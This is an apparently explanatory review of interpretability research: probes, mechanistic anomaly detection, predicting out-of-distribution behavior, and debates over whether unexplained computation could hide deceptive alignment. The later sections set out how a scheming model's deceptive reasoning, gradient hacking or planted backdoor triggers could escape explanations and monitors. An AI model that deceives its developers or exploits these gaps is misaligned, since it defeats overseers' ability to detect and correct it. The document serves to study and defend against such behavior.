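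Other work casts doubt on the reliability of raw probes. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on Gemma 3 27B scored 99.4% on familiar data but 0% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests. The HarmBench score depends on a fixed cutoff, and moving the cutoff might recover some of the loss. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so the result does not directly contradict DeepMind's. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can break probes that detect malicious prompts, including one with an AUROC of 99.8% on clean text.

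The broader evidence has not favored autoencoders as a basis for probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) reports that probes built on autoencoders sometimes beat other methods on single datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. DeepMind's team reduced its work on autoencoders, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later shift from reverse-engineering whole models to methods it can test on concrete safety tasks.

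### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A detector that looks for unusual inputs can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center, therefore suggests looking for unusual processing instead. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault. If a thief were about to swap in a fake, the model might predict the same picture for a different reason, and a detector should flag that case.

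The proposed method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted examples in which the model behaves as expected for the right reason.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's computation produces that behavior.
3. On a new input, measure how much of the output the same explanation accounts for, and raise an alarm if too much is left over.

People need not understand the explanation, as long as an algorithm can find and check it. But ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that there was a good chance it would be impossible to find explanations for large models. It suggested backdoors as a test case, because researchers can train a second mechanism into a model and see whether a detector flags its use.

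Experiments so far have used simpler statistical methods in place of such explanations. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" models that make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Their detector flagged untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 94%. However, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the usual name, "Alice", was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names for each behavior. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the "Alice" names and tested them on hard questions with new names. The table shows the average AUROC of detectors trained only on trusted examples. The first two detectors measure how isolated an input is from its nearest trusted neighbors.

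| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Estimated effects of attention heads on the answer | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Number of autoencoder features never active on trusted examples | not reported | 73.7% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Some detectors reached 100% on addition in both models. On questions about city populations, the best result for Llama was 58.1%, although the model had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

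Counting new features added little to a simpler detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, since the two methods' results across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.99. Results from detectors based on effects were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. These detectors were slightly worse overall but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report on the same project, found that the effect-based detectors did notably better on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Simply combining the two kinds of detector did not improve average performance.

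### An error's size and its effect

These experiments did not measure the effect of the reconstruction error, but they did measure effects separately from activations. The same distinction applies to the error. Its contribution to an answer is approximately

g · ε = ‖g‖ × ‖ε‖ × cos θ

where g is again the gradient of the logit difference and θ is the angle between it and the error. Suppose a model prefers complying with a request over refusing it by 2 logits, and g has a length of 1. An error with a length of 40 at right angles to g contributes nothing. An error with a length of 5 that points in the same direction as g contributes 5 logits, so without it the model would prefer refusing by 3. An alarm based on size would react to the harmless error and might ignore the one that determined the answer.

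The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect in real models too. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at one point in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks. The fraction of variance unexplained on a prompt had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with mistakes in predicting whether a combination of features would raise or lower the measured behavior. A score of how poorly the features' separate effects add up correlated more strongly with those mistakes (0.27 to 0.43). In *ReSAE* (2026), a new type of autoencoder explained less variance than the usual type but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers.

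A better detector would therefore estimate the error's effect on the model's output, either from the gradient or by replacing the error with one from a familiar input and running the model again. The gradient takes less compute but can miss effects that appear only when an activation crosses a threshold. Replacement detects these effects, but it creates an abnormal activation that may itself disturb the model.

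A large effect would not justify an alarm by itself, because errors also have large effects on ordinary inputs, as the attribution graphs for Qwen3-8B-Base showed. The detector would have to learn the normal range of effects from trusted examples and flag values outside it, much as Johnston and colleagues did with attention heads. It should also check whether the answer would change without the error, since an unusual effect of 1 logit matters little when the model's answer leads by 10.

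Even this detector would miss computation that leaves no reconstruction error. The trigger in a quirky model is an ordinary name, which an autoencoder might reconstruct almost perfectly. If a researcher has labeled the feature for that name "a person's name", the label is correct but omits that later layers use the feature to switch to wrong answers.

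## Can a partial explanation predict unfamiliar behavior anyway?

Checking one decisive step of a model's computation might be enough to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, even if the rest is ignored. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On altered prompts, the paper's best method predicted mistakes better than the model's own confidence or an ordinary probe did.

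### Five tasks with two changes each

The researchers chose five tasks for which earlier work had explained at least part of the mechanism. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect how the model solves the task.

| Task | What the model has to do | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency symbol | Typos and abbreviations |
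| Indirect object | Give the name that occurs only once | Names of Chinese poets, in Chinese | A rewritten story and question |
| RAVEL | Name a city's country | Labels in Japanese | Example cities all from one country |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice question | Options labeled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | An extra option, "The correct answer is A" |
| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passages from the books | Reworded instructions |

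These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The researchers measured success by AUROC, which here measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones (guessing scores 0.5).

### Copying one variable into familiar prompts

The paper's best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a simple account of the task. For the indirect object task, the main intermediate variable is whether the name that occurs only once came first or second in the opening pair. In this account, the model computes that position and then outputs the name there.

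To locate the variable, the researchers used pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. They searched for directions in the residual stream along which copying the state from one prompt to the other changes the answer as the account predicts. For the position variable, they used 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, at the second occurrence of the repeated name, around layers 9 to 12.

Suppose that in the test prompt, Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the shop, and Du Fu decided to give a book to someone. The right answer is "Li Bai", so the variable should be "first". In a familiar prompt, Mary and John were working at the school, and Mary decided to give a ring to someone. The model normally completes it with "John", the second name.

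The researchers run the familiar prompt but replace its position variable with the one from the test prompt:

new state = familiar state outside the 256 dimensions + test state inside them

If the test prompt produced a clear "first", the model should now answer "Mary", although Mary is giving the ring. The researchers repeat this with other familiar prompts, and the score is the share of them on which the model gives the expected answer. A score of 0.9 suggests the model got the test prompt right, while 0.5 suggests it may not have. A second version of the score uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

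Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute because it needs no extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the variable's value from the same dimensions. The score is the probability of the most likely value, so a state classified as "first" with 98% probability scores higher than one classified as "first" with 55% probability. However, a linear classifier can also give a very high score to a state far outside the familiar range, which is a drawback off-distribution.

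### How well the predictions held up

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. It improved the average AUC-ROC on changed prompts by 13.84% over earlier methods, the best of which averaged about 0.72. The table shows results for at least one change to each task. The confidence column shows results from the best of four ways to compute the model's confidence, and the probe uses the last token of the prompt.

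| Change | Confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL: examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
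| UnlearnHP: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded instructions | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the method had no general advantage over the ordinary probe, which scored higher on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907), MMLU (0.804 against 0.785) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919). But when the researchers rewrote the story in the indirect object task, the probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. A predictor's score on familiar prompts was therefore a poor guide to its score on changed ones.

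Confidence was unreliable in a different way, because nobody could have known in advance which measure of it to trust. On longer Harry Potter passages, the probability of the answer tokens scored 0.931 and the probability of the first few tokens scored 0.626. With reworded instructions, the first measure scored 0.491 and the second scored 0.739.

One experiment varied the size of the shift by changing the two example cities that the RAVEL prompt gives before asking about a third. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence predicted its mistakes as well as counterfactual simulation did (both scored about 0.93). When both came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best score from confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

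The results were weakest where researchers knew least about the mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, but the only known mechanism is for choosing among the lettered options. On the familiar version of MMLU, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

### What happens to the remainder

Huang and colleagues call everything outside the identified variable the background. They don't try to explain it, and average over it instead:

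P(answer | variable) = average over backgrounds of P(answer | variable, background)

The backgrounds come from familiar prompts. In the example, the 3,840 dimensions outside the variable keep the values they had in the sentence about Mary and John. A high score means the variable determines the answer across many familiar backgrounds.

These runs leave out the test prompt's background, which is the part most likely to be unusual. Suppose the position variable is "first", but something else in the network makes the model answer "Du Fu". If the researchers take the expected position from the model's actual answer, they get "second" and expect the familiar prompt to end with "John". It ends with "Mary", and the mismatch lowers the score. If they take the expected position from the test prompt, the variable passes the check and the wrong answer gets a high score.

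Counterfactual simulation can reveal that something outside the explanation determined an answer, but only when the comparison uses the answer the model has already given. It doesn't forecast what the model will do instead. Using the model's answer also lets a clearly encoded but wrong variable pass, because the variable agrees with the wrong answer.

The choice of test data made such takeovers less likely. The researchers define a distribution shift relative to the task's mechanism, not the model's training data, and they kept the instructions explicit so that the model would not switch to another task. They also excluded invalid outputs, such as replies that repeated the question. These made up less than 10% of outputs but included the clearest cases of the model doing something other than the task.

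The study shows that a partial explanation can be useful off-distribution when the model still uses the explained mechanism and that mechanism sometimes fails. This is an advantage over the simplified proxies that stopped matching their models under similar shifts. The study doesn't show what happens when the mechanism no longer affects the model's behavior.

### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a more practical problem. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. The models' balanced accuracies were only 57–74%, so it would help to know which verdicts to trust.

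The researchers looked for a six-dimensional subspace that controls the verdict, then used it to predict whether the verdict was right. They trained the predictors on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on new problems in the same language or another. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
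|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method by about 0.04 on average. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant advantage. Most of the gain for Qwen3-Coder came from recognizing problems on which the model judges badly. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts on different programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62.

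Changing the kind of problem hurt prediction more. The researchers trained predictors on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, the trained methods fell to 0.45–0.49, slightly worse than guessing. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the causal methods reached 0.68–0.70, but confidence, which needs no labeled examples, reached 0.67.

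A researcher can identify a real cause of a model's answer and still be unable to tell when the answer is wrong. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the subspace changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet value probing there scored only 0.52–0.58 on new languages, no better than with random subspaces. In Qwen3-Coder, subspaces that changed the verdict about as reliably did help with prediction. Huang and colleagues had found that better control usually came with better prediction on familiar prompts, though they too saw exceptions.

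Other recent results are also mixed. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) scores an answer by how large a change inside the model it withstands. Correct answers withstood larger changes on average, but in one test with Qwen2.5-7B the score's AUROC was only about 0.62. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), internal probes beat output-based measures on questions about common misconceptions but only tied them on standard questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform worse on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

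### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

Predicting that a model will make a mistake is easier than predicting what it will do instead. Li and colleagues attempted the harder prediction with 270 small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had both equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and proper nesting, or had neither, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. Strings such as "))((" have equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so a network's answers on them show which rule it learned.

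The researchers looked for attention heads that, at the end of a familiar string, distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Networks with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. A similar pattern predicted how 79 small language models turned unfamiliar English sentences into questions. These predictions used only internal measurements from familiar inputs, so they are direct evidence that a partial explanation can predict behavior off-distribution.

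The forecasts did not depend on knowing what the heads do. Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it, and accuracy on unfamiliar strings rose when the researchers made all the heads attend evenly. Across networks, the effect of this change on accuracy for familiar strings had a correlation of only 0.24 with its effect on accuracy for unfamiliar ones. A quarter of the heads of this type also switched to a different attention pattern on unfamiliar strings. The original attention pattern was a symptom of the rule, and learning what it indicated required many networks whose behavior the researchers could already observe, whereas nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of a large commercial model.

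Some one-layer networks in the same experiment clearly behaved as the worry predicts. They classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones, and the networks were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Only networks trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, followed the rule on unfamiliar strings. The evidence for a suppressed rule is indirect, since the researchers did not isolate the circuit, but nobody designed these networks to hide a second rule.

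### Drift toward a constant

Even without an explanation, a network's output might be predictable on very strange inputs, because it often approaches the constant that Kang and colleagues identified, which is the best guess to make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess gives each class a probability of 10%.

Such drift would limit the effect of a growing remainder, because the internal signal that fades on unfamiliar inputs includes both the explained and the unexplained computation. If an unexplained component normally adds 0.5 to a logit and its signal shrinks to a tenth, it adds only 0.05. The biases that remain are fixed and can be read from the weights. The same trend appeared with and without normalization layers.

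The drift occurs only if the unfamiliar input activates the network weakly, and an input unlike the training data can still strongly activate something the network has learned. Images designed to fool a digit classifier, for example, produced larger activations than ordinary ones in every layer. Another exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates toward the constant, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made it estimate higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

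Whether the constant favors a cautious answer also depends on the training objective. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is better. This network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier drifted toward a constant that did not favor abstaining, and it kept naming classes.

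### What language models fall back on

Language models have a constant of this kind too: the frequency of each token in ordinary text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that predictions move closer to these frequencies as a model becomes less certain, and identified neurons that help cause this. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced the effect to a single direction in the vector that produces the logits, in models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They write the prediction as

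P(token) ∝ (token's frequency)^λ × (evidence from the context)

λ ranges from 0, where the frequencies have no effect, to 1, where they count fully. λ stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words of a passage, but fell quickly when the text made sense. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and fell again as the second article continued.

How far a model falls back on token frequencies therefore depends on how much it can learn from the context. Unfamiliar situations can still provide plenty of information, since a fluent request about something new gives the model more to use than shuffled text does. Larger models generally relied less on token frequencies, as did 12 of 13 models with further training in reasoning or mathematics. Drift toward token frequencies may therefore offer less protection in more capable models.

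Falling back on common tokens can also cause mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, a three-billion-parameter Llama model had to divide cookies among a host and four friends. It chose a comma where the less common word "invited" would have led it to count the host, and got the answer wrong. Reducing λ by 35% at every token corrected this mistake and cut the model's errors on 1,536 such problems by 14.3%.

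Over a whole answer, the fallback can look like confident knowledge. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked the Pythia research models to list works by invented people, such as 25 manga by a made-up artist. The models never abstained. Smaller ones mostly repeated themselves, and the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

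Fine-tuning can change this default. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the questions it knew least about were always B or C, the model drifted toward an even split between B and C on new questions it knew little about. When the researchers instead labeled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen questions this way did not have that effect. The new questions resembled the training questions in style and differed only in how much the model knew about them, so the learned default might not carry over to a completely different kind of request.

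## Could the remainder hide a goal or a deception?

Safety researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well to keep them from correcting it. Such a model might pass every behavioral test and act differently once it had a real opportunity to pursue its goal, so researchers would like to find the deception inside the network. A partial explanation of the network could miss deception that fits in the unexplained remainder.

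### Would a goal have to hide on purpose?

An early dispute about this followed *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recommended the article on the AI Alignment Forum. One reader worried that researchers would learn to tell good stories about 95% of the weights while the other 5% hid something important, such as deception or mesa-optimization (a trained network itself searching for ways to achieve a goal).

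One reply is apparently by Hubinger, since it builds on a training method that Hubinger had proposed. The writer argued that the 5% could hide something so important only if the model concealed it deliberately, perhaps by gradient hacking, which means influencing its own training. The writer offered this as a hypothesis, but thought such machinery was quite unlikely to become unreadable by chance.

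A whole goal-seeking mechanism would be very unlikely to fall in the unexplained portion if each of its parts did so independently. For ten parts, each with a 5% chance, the probability is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But the parts of one mechanism are probably not independent. If the mechanism is rarely active or spread over several layers, a single weakness in the tool can conceal all of it. In Gemma 2 2B's circuit for verb agreement, many of the intermediate steps apparently ended up in the autoencoders' errors, though nobody had tried to hide them.

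Another reader made a similar objection in the original discussion, arguing that unreadable computation arises by default. The reader cited research on adversarial examples suggesting that image classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people. The reader agreed that the open question was whether something really big could be unreadable for the same reason. One possible case was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It might follow simple rules for moving between a few states, but those rules might be hard to recover from its weights.

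The verb agreement result supports the objection, at least for small pieces of computation. But pursuing a goal is a much larger task than matching a verb to its subject, and researchers would have more places to notice a larger mechanism.

If a model has to hide its deception on purpose, an incomplete tool might still be enough to prevent deception. The reply attributed to Hubinger proposed using the tool during training to steer the model away from deception before it could conceal anything. The tool would enforce a simple condition that rules out deception, such as myopia (caring only about immediate results). The writer conceded that a model might learn to satisfy the tool without meeting the condition, but expected this to be easier to handle than active concealment. The plan still depends on the disputed assumption that deception has to be hidden on purpose. If a tendency to deceive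 can form in computation that the tool doesn't cover, the tool cannot counter it.

### How often would deceptive reasoning have to run?

Vojta Kovařík raises a different challenge in *VojtaKovarik's Shortform*, a series of brief posts. In the example, a misaligned superintelligence pretends to be a helpful assistant except on inputs that would let it take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like the assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss, yet the system is deadly. Because nobody can tell in advance which inputs those are, Kovařík concluded that the percentage of loss explained could reliably detect a misaligned superintelligence only if it reached 100% on all possible inputs.

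In reply, others pointed out that an explanation should describe the network's internals as well as its behavior. A circuit for this superintelligence would contain a node for "can I take over the world", which researchers could see. They also argued that anyone who explains a high share of the loss in understandable terms must have learned a lot about the network, except on tasks with a known good algorithm. For example, a programmer can match the outputs of a network that adds numbers without learning how it adds. On such tasks, researchers also need a test like causal scrubbing. Kovařík accepted much of this and narrowed the claim, saying that the score "isn't enough to get guarantees".

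One defender of the score argued that an explanation that recovers 99.9% of the loss on a random sample of the training data, and also passes a test like causal scrubbing, would probably capture almost everything interesting that training had put into the model. In typical stories of deceptive alignment, on a fairly large share of inputs the AI reasons about whether to deceive, so an explanation could not reach 99.9% without covering that reasoning. The defender conceded that researchers might still miss the key 0.1%, or that a mechanism might have entered the model some other way, such as through gradient hacking or a backdoor.

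The argument depends on how much loss the unexplained 0.1% can contain. An explanation can leave out a piece of reasoning and still reach its score if

p × v ≤ (1 − s) × G

Here p is the share of inputs on which the model uses the reasoning, and v is how much the loss rises on those inputs if the explanation omits that reasoning. The score is s, and G is the gap in loss between the baseline and the full model.

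Suppose the gap is 7 nats, so a score of 99.9% leaves 0.007 nats unexplained. If the model uses some reasoning on only 1% of inputs, and that reasoning contributes 0.5 nats on those inputs, its average contribution over all inputs is 0.005 nats, which fits inside the remainder. If the model uses it on 10% of inputs, the average contribution is 0.05 nats. An explanation that omitted it would then score at most 99.3%, so an explanation that scores 99.9% has to include it.

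The table shows the largest share of inputs on which the model could use the reasoning without an explanation having to include it.

| Loss recovered | Loss left unexplained (nats) | Reasoning worth 0.5 nats | Reasoning worth 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.35 | 70% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.07 | 14% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.007 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 0.0007 | 0.14% | 1.4% |

These are upper limits, because they are based on the assumption that the explanation misses nothing else. A harsher baseline, such as setting activations to zero, would widen the gap and raise the limits.

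The defense therefore works for reasoning that is both common and helpful to the model's predictions. In typical stories of deceptive alignment, the deceptive reasoning is common but need not help the predictions. A model might check on every input whether it can safely act on its goal, find that it can't, and continue as usual. An explanation that replaced this check with a constant "no" would lose nothing. Causal scrubbing would not reveal the omission either, because it would replace the check's output with its output on another familiar input, which would also be "no". The detector in the two-path image classifier also had a constant output on natural images.

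If deceptive reasoning produces the good behavior, an explanation would have to include that reasoning to score highly. For example, a model might work out each answer by predicting what a helpful assistant would do and then imitating it. Omitting that calculation would damage almost every answer. But a researcher who included it might still describe it as an attempt to help and miss the motive behind it.

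Loss is also an average over tokens, and reasoning that runs throughout a conversation may change only a few of them. Suppose the reasoning runs in 10% of conversations and lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on one in 100 of their tokens. Omitting it from an explanation would raise the average loss by 0.0005 nats, which would fit within the remainder of an explanation that scored 99.99%. The average also depends on the choice of data. Reasoning about its own situation probably does little to help a model predict a recipe from a web page, so deceptive reasoning could be rare in ordinary training text but common when the model works as an agent.

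Frequent reasoning does give researchers many chances to observe it. A check that runs on every input leaves activity that a probe or autoencoder might detect, even if removing the check would not change the loss. But researchers must still be able to recognize what the activity means, and a high score doesn't guarantee that they can.

### How much can a small loss contain?

Even a remainder of 0.007 nats can matter, because a strong model's loss is hard to improve. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, 0.01 nats corresponded to more than a sixth of the training compute. One comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that the problem gets worse as models improve. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 might change its predictions a lot, while in GPT-4 the surviving 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. A similar change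 in output could therefore conceal far more damage in GPT-4. This is a conjecture, since nobody can count all the circuits in either model.

Existing explanations are also far from 99.9%. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the less important components of their model, its loss rose by 0.13 nats. An omission of that size could include reasoning that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on 26% of tokens. Their score measures how well the selected components reproduce the model's predictions, but people do not yet understand all of those components.

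### Planted triggers

Researchers have trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and then to misbehave. If the trigger is rare, the model's average behavior can still look normal. If the trigger never appears in the test data, an explanation of the model that leaves out the planted behavior can score 100%.

The defender's argument already makes an exception for backdoors. It also concerns the loss on the model's actual training data, which includes the trigger. Suppose someone put the trigger into 1% of the training examples, and the planted mechanism lowers the loss by 2 nats on each. The mechanism then contributes an average of 0.02 nats on that data. An explanation that recovers 99.9% of a 7-nat gap leaves out only 0.007 nats, so it would have to include the mechanism. Researchers who don't know that someone altered the training data would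 probably test on clean text, where the mechanism contributes nothing, and miss it.

Planted triggers cannot show how often ordinary training produces hidden goals, because the researchers chose the behavior and supplied examples that rewarded it.

### Running only the part people understand

Kovařík's objection does not apply if people use the explanation in place of the original system. A commenter in the 2020 discussion had already suggested rewriting the understood 95% as a new, fully transparent program and discarding the rest. The loss in performance would show how much the missing 5% mattered. Another commenter hoped that training networks to be easier to interpret would raise the understood share to 99.9%, so that discarding the remainder would barely reduce performance.

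The idea returned in 2025, in the discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. One reader proposed running only the 99.9% of a model that is understood, without the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit. This would remove any deception confined to the unexplained part, and the simplified model might still be good enough to automate research or oversee the original.

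In reply, one commenter wrote that existing explanations account for more like 20–50% of the small parts of a model they address. Another questioned whether a reconstruction counts as understanding. A sparse autoencoder's features have exact numerical strengths, which can carry information that the features' labels leave out. The reconstruction would preserve that information, so a deception could survive inside the "understood" part. This commenter also worried that the small rules in a very long list could each make sense alone but combine in unexpected ways. Even so, the commenter thought the main obstacle was feasibility, and that the plan could help if researchers could make it work.

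### Positions in 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that training might lead AI systems to develop an ability to deceive people. He wrote that developers who can't see inside a model cannot meaningfully predict such behavior or easily rule it out, and he called for tools that show a model's internal workings much more clearly.

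In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argued that people who make a common version of this argument hold behavioral tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also have errors and often miss things. They reason that a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had himself once believed that looking inside a model was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

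Proving that something is absent is especially hard. Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure it contained no deception. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd rules and half-learned behaviors. Nanda guessed that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but was not sure. This guess resembles the 2020 argument that a goal would not become unreadable by chance.

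Nanda was more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, and thought that a failure to find any would be weak evidence that there was none. How weak depends on how often the tools detect deception. Suppose researchers think a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and their tools would detect the deception half the time, with no false alarms. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the tools would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Researchers can estimate detection rates by planting deceptions in models and testing whether the tools find them, but a deception that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find than a planted one.

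The post recommended combining several imperfect safeguards. If a behavioral test and an internal monitor each miss 10% of deceptions, and their misses are independent, only 1% of deceptions escape both. If they miss the same cases, adding the monitor doesn't help. A monitor that covers part of the computation can therefore be useful if behavioral tests tend to catch the deceptions it misses.

Some commenters set a more modest goal for interpretability, and others questioned whether it was the right priority. One argued that researchers only need to know whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling across successive models, which doesn't require a complete list of features. Another, who studies ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that the model was deceptive, and added that finding deception would not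 obviously help anyone deploy a model they already knew was scheming.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more pessimistic in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a model whose weights take up terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Compression keeps the general patterns but loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. They cited a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one dataset but responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in another. They also cited a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, which found components that seemed responsible for a task but performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

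The examples fit the evidence that circuits and labels often fail on unfamiliar inputs. The argument from length is weaker, since a researcher looking for deception needs to find one mechanism, not summarize the whole network. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, such as a pattern associated with honesty. This may be more practical, but these patterns also describe only part of the computation, so they could miss the same edge cases.

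In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained their team's shift to more practical work. Nanda pointed to Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simple steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, had worked better there than more complex methods. Steering can help researchers see how a model behaves when this awareness seems to be absent. The whole network still runs during such a test, so the behavior also reflects the unexplained computation.

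### What interpretability teams claim in 2026

Anthropic says it can now describe what happens inside a model in ordinary words, and that this helps it catch unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning. In one study, its researchers trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into text. In another, they found what they call a mental workspace, which holds thoughts that don't appear in Claude's output. Even if these methods make deception easier to detect, it doesn't follow that researchers can rule it out.

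The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and combines the tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mainly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. This version more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. But an average barely reflects a connection that matters on only a few tokens, and a cluster with poor readouts may still contain computation that affects behavior.

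Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had spent the past year shifting its focus. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

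Developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect activations could help detect these problems, but they could still miss problems in computation they don't cover.

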